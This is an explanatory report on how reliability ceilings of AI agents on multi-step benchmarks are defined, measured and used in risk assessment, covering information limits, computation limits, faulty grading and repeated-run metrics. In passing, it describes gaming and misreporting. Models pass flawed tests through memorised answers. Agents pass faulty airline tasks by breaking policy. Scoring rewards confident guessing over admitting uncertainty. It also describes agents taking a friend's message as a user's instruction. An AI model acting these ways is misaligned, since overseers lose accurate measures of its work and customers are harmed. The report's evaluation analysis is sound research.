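# Reliability ceilings of AI agents on multi-step tasks and their use in deployment risk assessment

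## Agents, multi-step benchmarks and the meanings of "reliability ceiling"

A reliability ceiling is an upper limit on how often an AI agent completes tasks that take many steps. A company that plans to give its refund requests to an agent needs to know this limit to estimate how much of the work will still go wrong. Someone assessing whether a system is dangerous may reason that if an agent rarely finishes long, difficult tasks, perhaps it will rarely finish harmful ones. Both conclusions depend on the kind of limit, and researchers use the word "ceiling" for at least four quantities, which have different causes and support different conclusions.

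### How a language model becomes an agent

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. Asked to return a pair of shoes, it can write a letter to the shop, but it cannot open the order. An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools to work towards a goal in several steps. A tool is a function that the model calls by writing out its name and arguments, such as one that searches a database, runs a command on a computer or sends an email. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a report on agents that work across organisational boundaries, distinguishes an agent from a plain prompt by this loop, in which the model plans how to make progress, acts on its environment with its tools, and repeats.

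The software around the model is the scaffold, often called a harness. It gives the model tools, memory, instructions and a budget. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes each step. The model receives the context, which contains all the earlier messages, and generates a response, which may include reasoning, ordinary text and calls to tools. The environment sends back a result, such as the output of a command. The scaffold adds the response and the result to the context, and the next step begins. A mistake at one step is therefore part of what the model reads at the next, which is one reason long tasks are hard. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that mistakes can propagate and compound.

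An agent consists of a model and a scaffold, and its score depends on both. Bjarnason and colleagues ran the open-weights model Devstral-2 on the same 500 programming tasks in two scaffolds. It solved 63.5% of the tasks on average in nano-agent, a minimal scaffold they built themselves, and 34.9% in R2E-Gym, which has more features. Someone who saw only the R2E-Gym result would have badly underestimated how much of this work Devstral-2 can do.

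### One task from instruction to check

A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks, each with a check for whether an attempt succeeded. For multi-step tasks, the check usually examines the state of the environment after the agent finishes. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends with the message "Your flight has been booked", where the attempt succeeds only if a reservation exists in the database.

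*τ-bench* (2024) tests agents on customer-service work. In one of its retail tasks, a customer wants to return an item from a delivered order and has questions whose answers are amounts of money. A second language model plays the customer, working from a written instruction that the agent never sees. Between messages to the customer, the agent looks things up in the shop's order database, which it can read or change only through a set of permitted calls.

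When the conversation ends, a program compares the result with the answer key. The attempt succeeds if the agent made exactly one change to the database, returning item 2366567022 from order W2890441 with the refund going to a particular credit card, and if its messages to the customer contained the figures 54.04 and 41.64. The conversation can otherwise take any course. The attempt fails if the agent refunds the wrong card, makes an additional return or gives a wrong figure in the reply, even if it does everything else correctly.

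Other benchmarks follow the same pattern. AppWorld simulates a person's everyday apps. According to *AppWorld-UL* (2026), each task comes with a program that proves it can be solved and tests that compare the databases before and after, to check that every expected change was made and no others. SWE-bench Verified, the source of the 500 programming tasks above, gives the agent a problem report from a real software project and runs the project's tests on the repair. GAIA consists of questions that require web browsing and work with files, and it accepts only exact answers. The number of steps varies widely, even within one benchmark. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (Lia and Dipta, 2026) reports between 7 and 649 calls per task in a sample of AppWorld, with a median of 27.

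A run is one complete attempt by an agent at one task. The success rate is the share of runs that pass the check. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) explains that engineers use "reliability" to mean how likely a system is to do its job for a given length of time in given conditions. The success rate is a narrow version of this. On a benchmark, the check defines the job, the scaffold and simulated environment are the conditions, and task length replaces time.

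### What a single percentage leaves open

The same agent can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Language models normally choose their words partly at random, and one different word early on can lead to a different plan. Switching off the randomness does not eliminate this variation, because small numerical differences in the computation remain. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each of their agents on the whole of SWE-bench Verified ten times. The gap between an agent's best and worst scores was between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points, depending on the agent and its settings. Most published scores come from a single run through the tasks.

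More runs reduce this noise in the average. But even a precisely measured average doesn't show whether an agent with a 60% success rate fails on the same tasks every time or fails at random. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure called outcome consistency that separates these cases. It is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of runs that pass on a given task. A task that the agent always passes or always fails contributes 1, and a task that it passes half the time contributes 0.

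Lia and Dipta construct an example with ten tasks and four runs of each. In each of its three versions, 24 of the 40 runs pass. The last column gives the result of the consistency formula for their numbers.

| Pattern of failure | Passed in all four runs | Passed in some runs | Never passed | Outcome consistency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same tasks every time | 6 tasks | 0 tasks | 4 tasks | 1.00 |
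| Scattered over nearly all tasks | 0 tasks | 9 tasks | 1 task | 0.25 |
| Mixed | 3 tasks | 5 tasks | 2 tasks | 0.55 |

If the failures follow the pattern in the top row, a user can find out which four tasks to avoid giving the agent, and retrying them wastes money. If the failures are scattered, the agent can do nearly every task but can't be relied on for any of them. An assessor who has only the 60% figure can't tell which kind of agent they are assessing.

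Real agents differ in this way. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times on each task of two benchmarks and found low outcome consistency throughout. On Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, one agent with an accuracy of 68.5% has an outcome consistency of 0.84, while another with 62.8% has only 0.60. An agent with an accuracy of 12.9% also reaches 0.84, because repeated failure on the same task counts as consistent. In *ScienceIDE* (2026), a benchmark made from scientific software, 28.0% of model-task pairs had both a success and a failure within the first three attempts. The Gemini model tested had mixed results on 33 of 85 tasks, and OpenAI's Astra on eight.

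### Four quantities under one name

The *task limit* is the highest success rate that any agent could reach, given the information available in the task and how the benchmark grades it, so a better model cannot raise it. Suppose the shop's customer wanted to return one of two identical orders but could not say which, and the database held no clue. If the check accepted only one of them, the best possible agent would be right half the time.

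*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, preprint, July 2026) uses "reliability ceiling" in roughly this sense. The ceiling is the share of the uncertainty about the right output that the input can resolve. Majumdar calls it "a property of the task distribution" and proves that no model can exceed it. It is a ratio between two amounts of information, not a benchmark score, so a ceiling of 0.8 does not mean that four runs in five can succeed.

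The *retry limit* is the share of tasks that a given agent solves at least once when allowed many attempts. It depends on both the model and its scaffold. Lia and Dipta, writing in September 2026 about the environments in which agents work, call this share the ceiling. With four attempts per task, the open-weights model GLM-5 passed 65.6% of its runs on their unmodified tasks and solved 87.5% of the tasks at least once. The 87.5% figure counts success in any of four attempts, so it is not the best success rate to expect from a single run.

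A retry limit also does not measure how consistently the agent solves the tasks it can solve. In one setting of *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of 25 banking tasks with eight attempts at each, the models Sol and Grok each solved 20 tasks at least once, but Sol solved eight of them on every attempt and Grok solved one.

A tester cannot observe the retry limit directly, because every test ends after a finite number of runs. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a study of small coding agents, the baseline agent failed 83 of 128 tasks in all eight runs. Two modified versions of the agent then attempted each of those 83 tasks eight more times in total, and solved seven of them at least once. The paper remarks that "'Never' is a statement about our runs," and interprets the seven successes as what the unmodified agent would also have produced with more runs, rather than as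 an effect of the modifications.

The *measured maximum* is the best score recorded so far under a stated setup. It depends on which models the testers tried, in which scaffold, and with how large a budget. A team that tested Devstral-2 only in R2E-Gym would have recorded a maximum a little over half the score it achieved elsewhere.

Majumdar also uses "ceiling" for this quantity. For a numerical illustration, the preprint selects benchmarks where the five highest scores are close together and treats the top score as an "empirical ceiling". On most of the writing benchmarks, the scores cluster well below the maximum, which Majumdar takes as a sign that information is missing from the task. Missing information may be the cause, but leading models share much of their training, and a shared weakness would produce the same clustering.

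The *upper bound* is the highest true success rate compatible with the test results at a stated confidence level. If an agent passes 4 of 10 independent runs, its true success rate could be as high as about 70% at 95% confidence. If it passes 40 of 100, the bound falls to about 49% because there is more evidence, although the observed rate is still 40% and the agent may be exactly the same. Bjarnason and colleagues use "bound" differently. Their "optimistic bound" is the share of tasks solved at least once in several attempts, which is a retry limit and has no confidence level.

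In another use of the term, Lia and Dipta's abstract describes an agent's score in a tidy test environment as a ceiling on its real-world performance. Across 16 models, the average pass rate fell from 69.5% to 31.3% when they added four everyday hazards to the test environment, such as a message from a friend who wants the task changed. Rabanser and colleagues use "ceiling effects" for cases where most models score too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish them. The term has no generally agreed meaning, and a single paper may use it in two senses.

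If an assessor learns that an agent succeeds at most 40% of the time, what that rules out depends on the kind of ceiling. If the 40% is a task limit, a better model won't raise it, though a clearer instruction or one more document might. If it is a retry limit, the agent may still do two tasks in five perfectly every time. A measured maximum rules out very little about next month's performance, because another scaffold may do better. An upper bound excludes higher success rates, with a stated chance of error, but only for this agent in this setup on tasks like the ones in the test.

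The answer also depends on what the assessor is worried about. Unattended office work requires high reliability. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) observes that an automation that succeeds 80% of the time still needs supervision, so an agent that cannot exceed 40% on such work is unsuitable for unattended use. Danger is harder to infer from the success rate. A low ceiling is evidence against harms that require the agent to succeed, but a harm such as a refund to the wrong card would occur among the 60% or more of runs that fail.

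## Limits set by the task: missing information, computation and faulty grading

A task can limit an agent's reliability because information needed for the right answer is missing, because working out the answer takes too much computation, or because the benchmark's check rejects correct work. Improving the agent cannot raise these limits. There are published proofs about missing information and computation, but they establish less about agents than they first appear to. There is little theory about faulty grading, but it greatly lowers the limit on some well-known benchmarks.

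### How much the request determines

Majumdar measures missing information with two quantities from information theory. Entropy, written H(Y), is the uncertainty about the right output Y before anyone reads the request. Its unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty that one yes-or-no question removes when both answers are equally likely. Mutual information, written I(X;Y), is the part of that uncertainty that the input X removes. The reliability ceiling, in Majumdar's sense, is the ratio of the two:

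R* = I(X;Y) / H(Y)

If the input fully determines the right output, R* is 1. If the input has no bearing on it, R* is 0.

Suppose an airline's agent has to change a customer's booking, and the customer could mean any of 16 flights, all equally likely. The entropy is 4 bits, because four yes-or-no questions that each halve the list would identify the flight. The customer writes "my Friday morning flight to Chicago", which fits two of the 16. The request has removed three of the four bits, so R* is 0.75. But even the best possible agent has to pick between two equally likely flights and will be right half the time, so the task limit is 50%. If the agent asks whether the customer means the 7:00 or the 9:40, the reply removes the last bit, which raises R* to 1 and the task limit to 100%.

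Majumdar's Theorem 1 proves that no model can exceed R*. The proof uses the data-processing inequality, a standard result that processing a message cannot add information about something outside it. A language model turns the request X into an internal representation T and generates its output Ŷ from T. Each stage works only from the one before, so it can lose information about the right answer Y but cannot gain any. Therefore I(Ŷ;Y) ≤ I(T;Y) ≤ I(X;Y), and dividing by H(Y) gives the ceiling. The proof assumes that the model is connected to the right answer only through the request, which is not true of a model that saw the answer during training.

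Majumdar divides the uncertainty that remains after the request into two parts. Further facts, such as the departure time in the example, could remove the resolvable part, δr. The subjective part, δu, depends on the person who will judge the result. Two customers with the same budget and dates might both ask for "a comfortable hotel" and approve of different ones. Together with R*, the two parts satisfy R* + δr + δu = 1. More training data and larger models do not change either part, because they only bring a model closer to the best prediction it could make from the input.

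Added context can close the resolvable gap. Theorem 2 shows that extra information never lowers R*, raises it by at most δr, and cannot raise it above 1 − δu. Majumdar counts retrieval (fetching documents into the model's input), worked examples in the prompt and tool use as ways of adding information. The theorem describes an ideal predictor, which can ignore a useless document, whereas a real model may perform worse when given one.

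Majumdar uses this split to derive a rule for companies that want to automate work. A company can automate a task directly if the input determines the output. If facts are missing, it should supply them first, and it can work out in advance how much they could help at most. If the right output depends on someone's taste, a person should keep doing that part of the job.

### What an agent can find out for itself

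An agent can gather information beyond the opening request. In τ-bench, for example, it can question the simulated customer and search the order database, and each reply or search result is extra context in the sense of Theorem 2. The limit for an agent therefore depends on everything it could find out during the task, and may be far higher than the R* of the first message. An agent that doesn't ask which Chicago flight the customer means will fail half the time, but those failures are the agent's fault because the task's limit is 100%.

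Majumdar's theory fits some features of agents badly. In its setting, the right output stays the same while information arrives, but an agent acts as it learns. If it cancels the 7:00 flight before asking the customer, the reply may come too late. The cap in Theorem 2 also requires that the added context contain no clue to the judge's private preferences. A company's internal documents would usually meet that condition, but a conversation with the customer who will judge the hotel does not. If the agent can ask whether the customer prefers a quiet hotel or a central one, some of what the theory classes as subjective becomes a fact the agent can find out. The subjective gap remains if the agent can't reach the judge or the judge is undecided. Majumdar also leaves open whether splitting a task into subtasks improves reliability, although many agent systems do this.

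A model can still fail when R* is 1. A question about a person's birthday has one right answer, so the input determines the output, but the model has to know the date. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to reply only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates. A model can't infer one person's birthday from other people's. For facts of this kind, the paper derives a minimum error rate for a base model, meaning one that has had only its initial training on a large body of text. The error rate is at least the share of such facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model can be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

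The result concerns what a model has learned, so it is not a limit set by the task for an agent that can search the web. A model can also avoid the error by answering "I don't know".

### Why R* is not a success rate

In the Chicago example, R* is 0.75 and the task limit is 50%, but tasks with the same R* can have different limits. Suppose three quarters of customers name their exact flight and the rest give no clue. The average remaining uncertainty is again 1 bit out of 4, but the best agent succeeds 77% of the time. If every request instead makes one flight 88% likely, and the other 15 flights share the remaining 12%, R* is still about 0.75 and the limit is 88%. The limits differ because entropy measures how widely the possibilities are spread, while the best agent's success rate depends only on how likely its best guess is.

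The task limit can also be much higher than R*. Two programmers may fix the same bug with different code, and the bug report does not determine which version a benchmark uses as its reference. R* is therefore below 1, but tests that accept either fix allow a 100% success rate. Majumdar recommends grading against several acceptable reference answers, partly because grading against a single reference makes the ranking of models vary by chance from one test to the next.

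Majumdar's Proposition 4 does connect R* to a success rate. Rearranged, it gives this bound:

success rate ≤ 1 + R* − (H(Y) − log 2N) / (L log V)

Here L is the length of the output in tokens, the word fragments a language model writes in. V is the number of tokens the model can choose from, and N is the largest number of outputs that could count as close enough to a given one. If the agent in the flight task replies with one of 16 symbols, only one of which is correct, the bound becomes R* + 0.25 with logarithms to base 2. The table compares this bound with the true limit.

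| Flights that fit the request | R* | True task limit | Bound from Proposition 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 0 | 6.25% | 25% |
| 8 | 0.25 | 12.5% | 50% |
| 4 | 0.50 | 25% | 75% |
| 2 | 0.75 | 50% | 100% |
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 125% |

The bound is correct in every row, but it is loose, and it rules nothing out once the request has narrowed the choice to two flights. A realistic output format makes it even looser. If the agent writes the flight number as three tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, the bound is 94% even when the request gives no information and the true limit is 6.25%.

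The bound is always higher than R*, not just in this example, because H(Y) can never exceed L log V. When the input nearly determines the output, R* is close to 1 and the bound permits almost any success rate. Many agent tasks are like this, including the τ-bench refund, where the shop's records, its rules and the customer's answers together determine what the database should contain at the end.

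Majumdar acknowledges that R* is not directly observable and that estimating it from a finite sample is an open problem. The theory explains why a missing document or an unasked question limits success, which helps in deciding how to improve a task, but it does not provide a percentage for a risk assessment.

### Errors that spread through a long output

R* applies before the model has written anything. Majumdar's other results concern how far a model falls below it as the output grows longer. Because a language model reads its own earlier tokens as it writes, an early mistake can make later ones more likely. Proposition 5 bounds the probability that the whole output stays acceptably close to the right one:

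probability ≤ γ(L) · e^(−εL/2)

The term ε is the smallest chance of error at any token. The factor γ(L) is at most 1 and shrinks as earlier mistakes make new ones more likely. Even if earlier mistakes had no such effect, an ε of one in a thousand would give a bound of 61% for an output of 1,000 tokens and less than 1% for 10,000.

How fast γ(L) shrinks depends on what Majumdar calls the dependency kernel, which records how strongly any two positions in the output depend on each other. In computer code, the links are mostly local, so a mistake mostly affects nearby code, while in a poem, one wrong word can spoil a rhyme or an image many lines away. Majumdar concludes that code withstands errors better. The proof gives a minimum for γ(L) when links are local and a maximum when they are widespread, but it does not establish this conclusion because its constants do not guarantee that the first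 is always higher than the second.

The measurements are consistent with what Majumdar expects. Coding and mathematics showed local links, while news summaries and stories showed weak links spread throughout. The measurements used 500 samples from each of five datasets, but they covered at most 32 tokens of each output, or roughly one long sentence. An agent's run can extend to many thousands of tokens.

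For agents, the weakest point is Proposition 5's assumption that the distance from the right output never decreases. This is reasonable for text that goes out as it is written, but a coding agent can write a broken fix, run the project's tests, read the error message and replace the fix with a working one. The check examines only the final state, which no longer contains the mistake. So the exponential decline is not proven for agents that can undo their work, and whether their errors compound over many steps has to be measured.

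Majumdar states in Proposition 7 that earlier mistakes cause fewer new ones if corrective feedback keeps the output at least as close to the right one as it would otherwise have been. The premise contains most of the conclusion. The discussion of which tasks allow such feedback is more useful. A program can check the syntax and brackets of half-finished code, but nobody can judge the overall coherence of a poem from its first three lines. Majumdar therefore recommends structured output, such as forms with typed fields. A booking form that rejects 31 June gives an agent this kind of feedback, but it will still accept 30 June when the customer wanted 29 June.

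### Tasks that need too much computation

An agent may have all the information it needs and still be unable to work out the answer. The distances between 20 cities fully determine the shortest route through them, so R* is 1, but finding that route takes a lot of calculation. Majumdar notes this gap in an appendix. In *Hallucination Stations*, Sikka and Sikka (2025) build a general argument on this gap and conclude that language models and the agents based on them cannot carry out tasks beyond a certain complexity or check whether others have done so correctly.

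The number of operations a standard language model performs to process an input of N tokens grows roughly as N²·d, where d is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. The content of the input does not affect this number. For example, the small model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct performs 109,243,372,873 operations on any input of 17 tokens, whether the text concerns renewable energy or a quadratic equation.

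Some tasks need more steps than that, whatever procedure is used. Sikka and Sikka support this with Hartmanis and Stearns's 1965 time-hierarchy theorem, which shows that more time makes more problems solvable. They derive from it their own theorem that if a prompt of N tokens contains a task whose complexity grows as n³ or faster, where n is smaller than N, the model or agent "will unavoidably hallucinate in its response".

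The conclusion is too strong even for a model without tools. Growth rates describe what happens as problems get larger and are a poor guide to a problem of a particular size. Multiplying two 10-by-10 matrices by the schoolbook method takes 1,000 multiplications, a tiny fraction of the 109 billion operations that Llama performs on 17 tokens. The model may still get the product wrong, but not because it has too few operations. The time-hierarchy theorem also shows only that sufficiently hard problems exist, not that any particular everyday task is one of them.

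The route example has a similar weakness. Checking that a route through 20 cities is the shortest by comparing it with every alternative means examining about 6 × 10¹⁶ routes. Sikka and Sikka state that they are excluding shortcuts. But a standard exact method, which builds up from the best routes through small groups of cities, needs on the order of n²·2ⁿ steps for n cities. For 20 cities, that is about 420 million steps, which an ordinary computer can do quickly.

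A model also performs a new round of computation for every token it writes, so it can do more computation by writing a longer answer. Reasoning models do this by writing out extensive working before they reply. Sikka and Sikka doubt that this provides enough computation for many complex tasks, because each round is still limited and the token allowance is far too small. They offer this as an intuition and leave a rigorous analysis to later work. They are right that no fixed allowance will be enough at every size for problems whose difficulty grows exponentially. They also cite experiments at Apple in which reasoning models collapsed on harder versions of the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs. Twenty discs require 1,048,575 moves, and a model that has to write out each one will run out of tokens.

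The argument is weakest in its step from models to agents. It assumes that the model has to do the calculation itself, but an agent with access to a computer can write and run a short program. A few lines of code will print all the moves for 20 discs, and *Hallucination Stations* itself includes an algorithm for matrix multiplication that a model could copy. *Toward Reliable Design of LLM-Enabled Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes systems that combine language models with database queries, optimisation solvers and verification tools. Sikka and Sikka acknowledge that researchers are developing composite systems to mitigate the limits they describe, and that several models together can do more than one model alone. Their theorem is nevertheless stated for "an LLM-based agent", with no exception for tools.

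The same reply applies to their claim about checking. Proving that no shorter route exists can be hard, but confirming that a route visits all 20 cities and is under 3,000 kilometres only requires checking the list of cities and adding up the distances. Most agent benchmarks rely on easy checks like this, and an agent can often run a similar one before it finishes.

Some problems are too large for any computer to solve exactly in the time available, so no agent will solve them exactly, even with tools. This limit applies equally to conventional software and to people, so it is a property of the task rather than a special weakness of language models. It does not translate directly into a success rate, because Sikka and Sikka count even a correct answer as a hallucination if the model did not carry out the task properly. A delivery company's agent that finds the shortest route by a rule of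 thumb would hallucinate by their definition but pass a benchmark that checks only the route. Agents can also make ordinary mistakes when using tools, such as choosing a wrong formula or misreading a result, and complexity theory can't predict how often they will do so.

### Faulty tests and answer keys

Errors in a benchmark can limit an agent's score even on routine work. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* excludes 24 of the 50 tasks originally in the airline part of τ-bench, leaving 26, because of problems in the grading or the task description. Some answer keys contained wrong passenger details, and others required the agent to cancel a flight against the airline's policy. Some descriptions were ambiguous, and some tasks referred to dates in the past, which made the requested action impossible.

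If correct work failed on all 24 of those tasks, an agent that followed the task descriptions and rules could score at most 26 out of 50, or 52%, on the original set. The best agent on Princeton's cleaned set has an accuracy of 83.1%. If it performed equally well on those 26 tasks and failed the other 24, it would score only 43% on the full set, and an assessor might conclude that it mishandles most customers. The faulty tasks would also inflate its outcome consistency, which counts repeated failure as consistent.

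The 52% figure is the strictest reading because it assumes that honest work never passes a faulty task. But an agent can guess correctly on an ambiguous task, and a faulty test may reject only some correct solutions. If f is the share of faulty tasks and q is the chance that honest work passes a faulty task, the cap is 1 − f(1 − q).

OpenAI audited two software repair benchmarks in 2026. On SWE-bench Verified, it examined 138 of the 500 problems, choosing ones that models often failed. At least 82 of these (59.4%), or 16.4% of the whole benchmark, had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. On SWE-bench Pro, it found flawed tests in about 30% of the problems. The table shows the caps these findings imply, first if honest work always fails a faulty task and then if it passes half the time.

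| Benchmark | Share of faulty tasks | Cap if honest work always fails them | Cap if it passes half the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| τ-bench, airline | 48% | 52% | 76% |
| SWE-bench Verified | at least 16.4% | 83.6% | 91.8% |
| SWE-bench Pro | about 30% | about 70% | about 85% |

The SWE-bench Verified caps assume that the other 362 problems are sound, and any further faults among them would lower the caps. The 59.4% rate cannot be applied to the whole benchmark, however. OpenAI chose problems that models often failed, and faulty tests are a common reason for failure, so the rate is probably much lower among the other problems. Extrapolating it would give a strict cap of about 41%, well below the 63.5% that Devstral-2 averaged in its better scaffold.

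A model can exceed an honest cap if it has memorised the answers. Suppose a problem report asks for a new warning message, and the hidden test looks for a function with a particular name that appears nowhere in the report. A competent programmer would choose some other name and fail, but a model whose training data included the project's actual repair can reproduce the expected name and pass. This is consistent with Majumdar's Theorem 1, because the model has information about the answer that did not come from the request. SWE-bench Verified draws on public software projects, whose repairs are easily available as training data.

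A score above the cap therefore needs an explanation, but it doesn't prove memorisation. The agent may have inferred the name from the style of the surrounding code, or the test may have been less restrictive than the auditors thought. An agent can also pass some of the τ-bench tasks with faulty answer keys by breaking the airline's policy, so a higher score may come from behaviour the airline would want to prevent.

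Even a correct answer key can reward the wrong behaviour. Kalai and colleagues point out that most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that always guesses will outscore one that admits uncertainty. If the airline's agent could not ask which Chicago flight the customer meant, it would score 50% by picking one and zero by declining to choose. The 50% task limit is the score of an agent that changes the wrong booking half the time. Kalai and colleagues want existing benchmarks to stop penalising admissions of uncertainty. If a wrong booking lost one point and declining scored zero, guessing between the two flights would average zero, the same as declining.

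## Success across repeated attempts at the same task

A task limit is the same for every agent, but how often a particular agent passes a task also depends on the agent, and only repeated runs can show this. Researchers use two measures. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs of a task succeeds. Chen and colleagues used it in 2021 to evaluate programs written by language models. Pass^k is the probability that all k runs succeed. τ-bench introduced it in 2024 to show the gap between what agents can do occasionally and what they do consistently.

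### One success probability for each task

Suppose that an agent has its own success probability on each task, written p_i for task i, and that its runs are independent. All k runs of task i then succeed with probability p_i^k, and all of them fail with probability (1 − p_i)^k. Averaging over the tasks, which E denotes, gives the two measures:

pass@k = 1 − E[(1 − p)^k]

pass^k = E[p^k]

With one run, pass@k and pass^k both equal the average success rate. With more runs, pass@k rises and pass^k falls. As k grows without limit, pass@k approaches the share of tasks with p above 0, because an agent with any chance of passing a task will eventually pass it. This share is the retry limit. Pass^k approaches the share of tasks with p equal to 1, because an agent that can fail a task will eventually fail it.

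Two agents can both score 60% in different ways. A steady agent always solves the same 60% of tasks and never solves the rest, while an erratic agent has a 60% chance of solving each task.

| Attempts per task (k) | Steady agent, pass^k | Steady agent, pass@k | Erratic agent, pass^k | Erratic agent, pass@k |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 60% | 60% | 36% | 84% |
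| 4 | 60% | 60% | 13.0% | 97.4% |
| 8 | 60% | 60% | 1.7% | 99.9% |
| No limit | 60% | 60% | 0% | 100% |

The erratic agent's pass^k is the lowest possible for its average success rate. Pass^k is the average of p^k across tasks, and because the curve p^k bends upwards, this is never below the k-th power of the average success rate. For example, an agent with success probabilities of 100% and 20% on two tasks has an average of 60%. Its pass^2 is the average of 100% and 4%, or 52%, while the square of 60% is 36%. The 16-point difference is the variance of p across the two tasks. Pass^k also cannot exceed the average success rate, since p^k is never larger than p. An agent that averages 60% can therefore have a pass^8 anywhere from 1.7% to 60%.

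The limits for large k are less useful in practice than they look. A language model that picks its words partly at random could produce the right actions for almost any task by chance, so p may be tiny but is rarely zero. If p is one in a thousand, eight attempts have a 0.8% chance of including a success. Similarly, an agent with a 99% chance of passing a task has only a 37% chance of passing it 100 times in a row. A pass@k or pass^k figure therefore means little without the value of k.

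*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe et al., 2026) estimates pass^k from n runs per task as the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run passed. If an agent passes a task in four of five runs, six of the ten possible pairs contain two successes, so pass^2 is 60%. Squaring the observed 80% would give 64%, which is too high on average because it also pairs each run with itself. Estimates from so few runs are uncertain and need confidence intervals.

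The two measures also suit different users. A programmer can generate ten repairs, run the project's tests on each and keep one that works, so pass@10 measures the programmer's chance of getting a working repair. The same applies to an attacker who can retry unnoticed. A shop that uses an agent to issue refunds can't select from ten attempts this way unless it can tell which one succeeded and undo the others. Otherwise, its customers experience the average success rate or pass^k.

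### The gap in measured runs

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested agents that operate a desktop computer on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks. GPT-5, in a scaffold called Agent S3, solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts but only about 36% in all ten, so it succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for roughly two tasks in five.

Three leading models also attempted each task three times. The table's fourth column shows what pass^3 would be if every task were equally hard for the model. The last column is pass^3 divided by the average success rate, which gives the chance that, after one success on a task, the next two runs both succeed.

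| Model | Average success rate | Pass^3 | Pass^3 if all tasks were equally hard | Next two runs succeed after one success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 61.2% | 34.6% | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 57.6% | 45.4% | 19.1% | 79% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 50.8% | 35.7% | 13.1% | 70% |

All three are much closer to the steady agent than to the erratic one. But after Kimi completes a task once, there is still a 30% chance that it will fail at least one of the next two attempts.

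The pattern is similar on Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 long tasks in ordinary office and technical software, where 22 models attempted each task three times. Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, counted 2,286 model-task pairs. The model passed all three runs in 12.5% of the pairs, none in 65.0%, and some but not all in the remaining 22.5%. The average success rate was about 24%, so nearly half of all successes came from these mixed pairs.

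Average success rates on business software also don't show which tasks an agent can complete every time. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 with only a command line and a file system completed 78.7% of 729 tasks on three business platforms. Suppose a company gave this agent ten similar requests for each type of task. If the agent's chance of success depended only on the type, it could complete all ten requests for anywhere from 9% to 79% of the types. The company would need the results for each type to know which ones it could leave to the agent.

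An agent's average success rate lies between its pass^k and its pass@k. Lia and Dipta found that pass@k can drop when the environment changes, so retries may not bring performance up to the pass@k measured in a test. They gave 13 models four attempts at each task after adding everyday hazards, such as misleading messages and tools that fail without indicating whether an action went through. For 12 of the models, the share of tasks solved at least once in four attempts was lower than the success rate of a single attempt without the hazards. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 44% of tasks at least once in four attempts with the hazards, compared with 93% in a single attempt without them.

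An increase in random mistakes would not produce a drop this large, because an agent with four attempts would recover from many of them. The hazards must have made failure nearly certain on many tasks. An agent that mistakes a friend's email for an instruction from its user will probably make the same mistake on the next attempt. The hazards also made the strongest models less consistent, which lowered the share of tasks they solved on every attempt.

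### The Princeton study

The broadest study of repeated runs is by Rabanser and colleagues, who presented the final version at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They argue that an agent's reliability involves more than how often it succeeds. They define twelve metrics in four groups, based on practice in aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries.

| Group | What the metrics measure |
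| --- | --- |
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same mix of actions, take them in the same order, and need similar amounts of time and money |
| Robustness | How much accuracy survives when tools fail, when data formats and tool interfaces change, and when someone rewords the instructions |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate, whether it is higher for successes than for failures, and a combined score for both |
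| Safety | How often the agent avoids breaking a rule, and how severe the violations are |

The study tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. It used the 165 tasks in GAIA and the 26 sound airline tasks from τ-bench. Besides the planned five runs of each task, the researchers reworded each task in five ways, made tool calls fail with a probability of 20%, and changed details such as field names and date formats. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100.

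Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but the overall reliability score, which averages the first three groups, improved only slightly. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and very small on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's fixed set of tools makes consistent behaviour easier, while an agent on the open web can go wrong in more ways.

Repeated runs used similar actions but often in a different order, which makes an agent's work harder to audit even when the result is correct. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The proposed explanation is that larger models can solve a task in more ways and so vary more between runs. Some of the smaller models' consistency may come from repeatedly failing the same tasks.

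Most models handled failed tools and changed formats well, but several performed much worse on GAIA when the instructions were reworded. An agent that misreads a request on GAIA can run a different web search and base every later step on the mistake, whereas on τ-bench it still chooses from a small number of permitted actions.

A company that wants its agent to pass doubtful cases to a person needs the agent's confidence to be lower on tasks it is more likely to fail. Recent models estimated their overall success rate more accurately, but on GAIA their confidence had not become better at predicting which tasks they would fail. If an agent succeeds on 70% of tasks and reports 70% confidence every time, its confidence is accurate on average but useless for deciding which cases to check.

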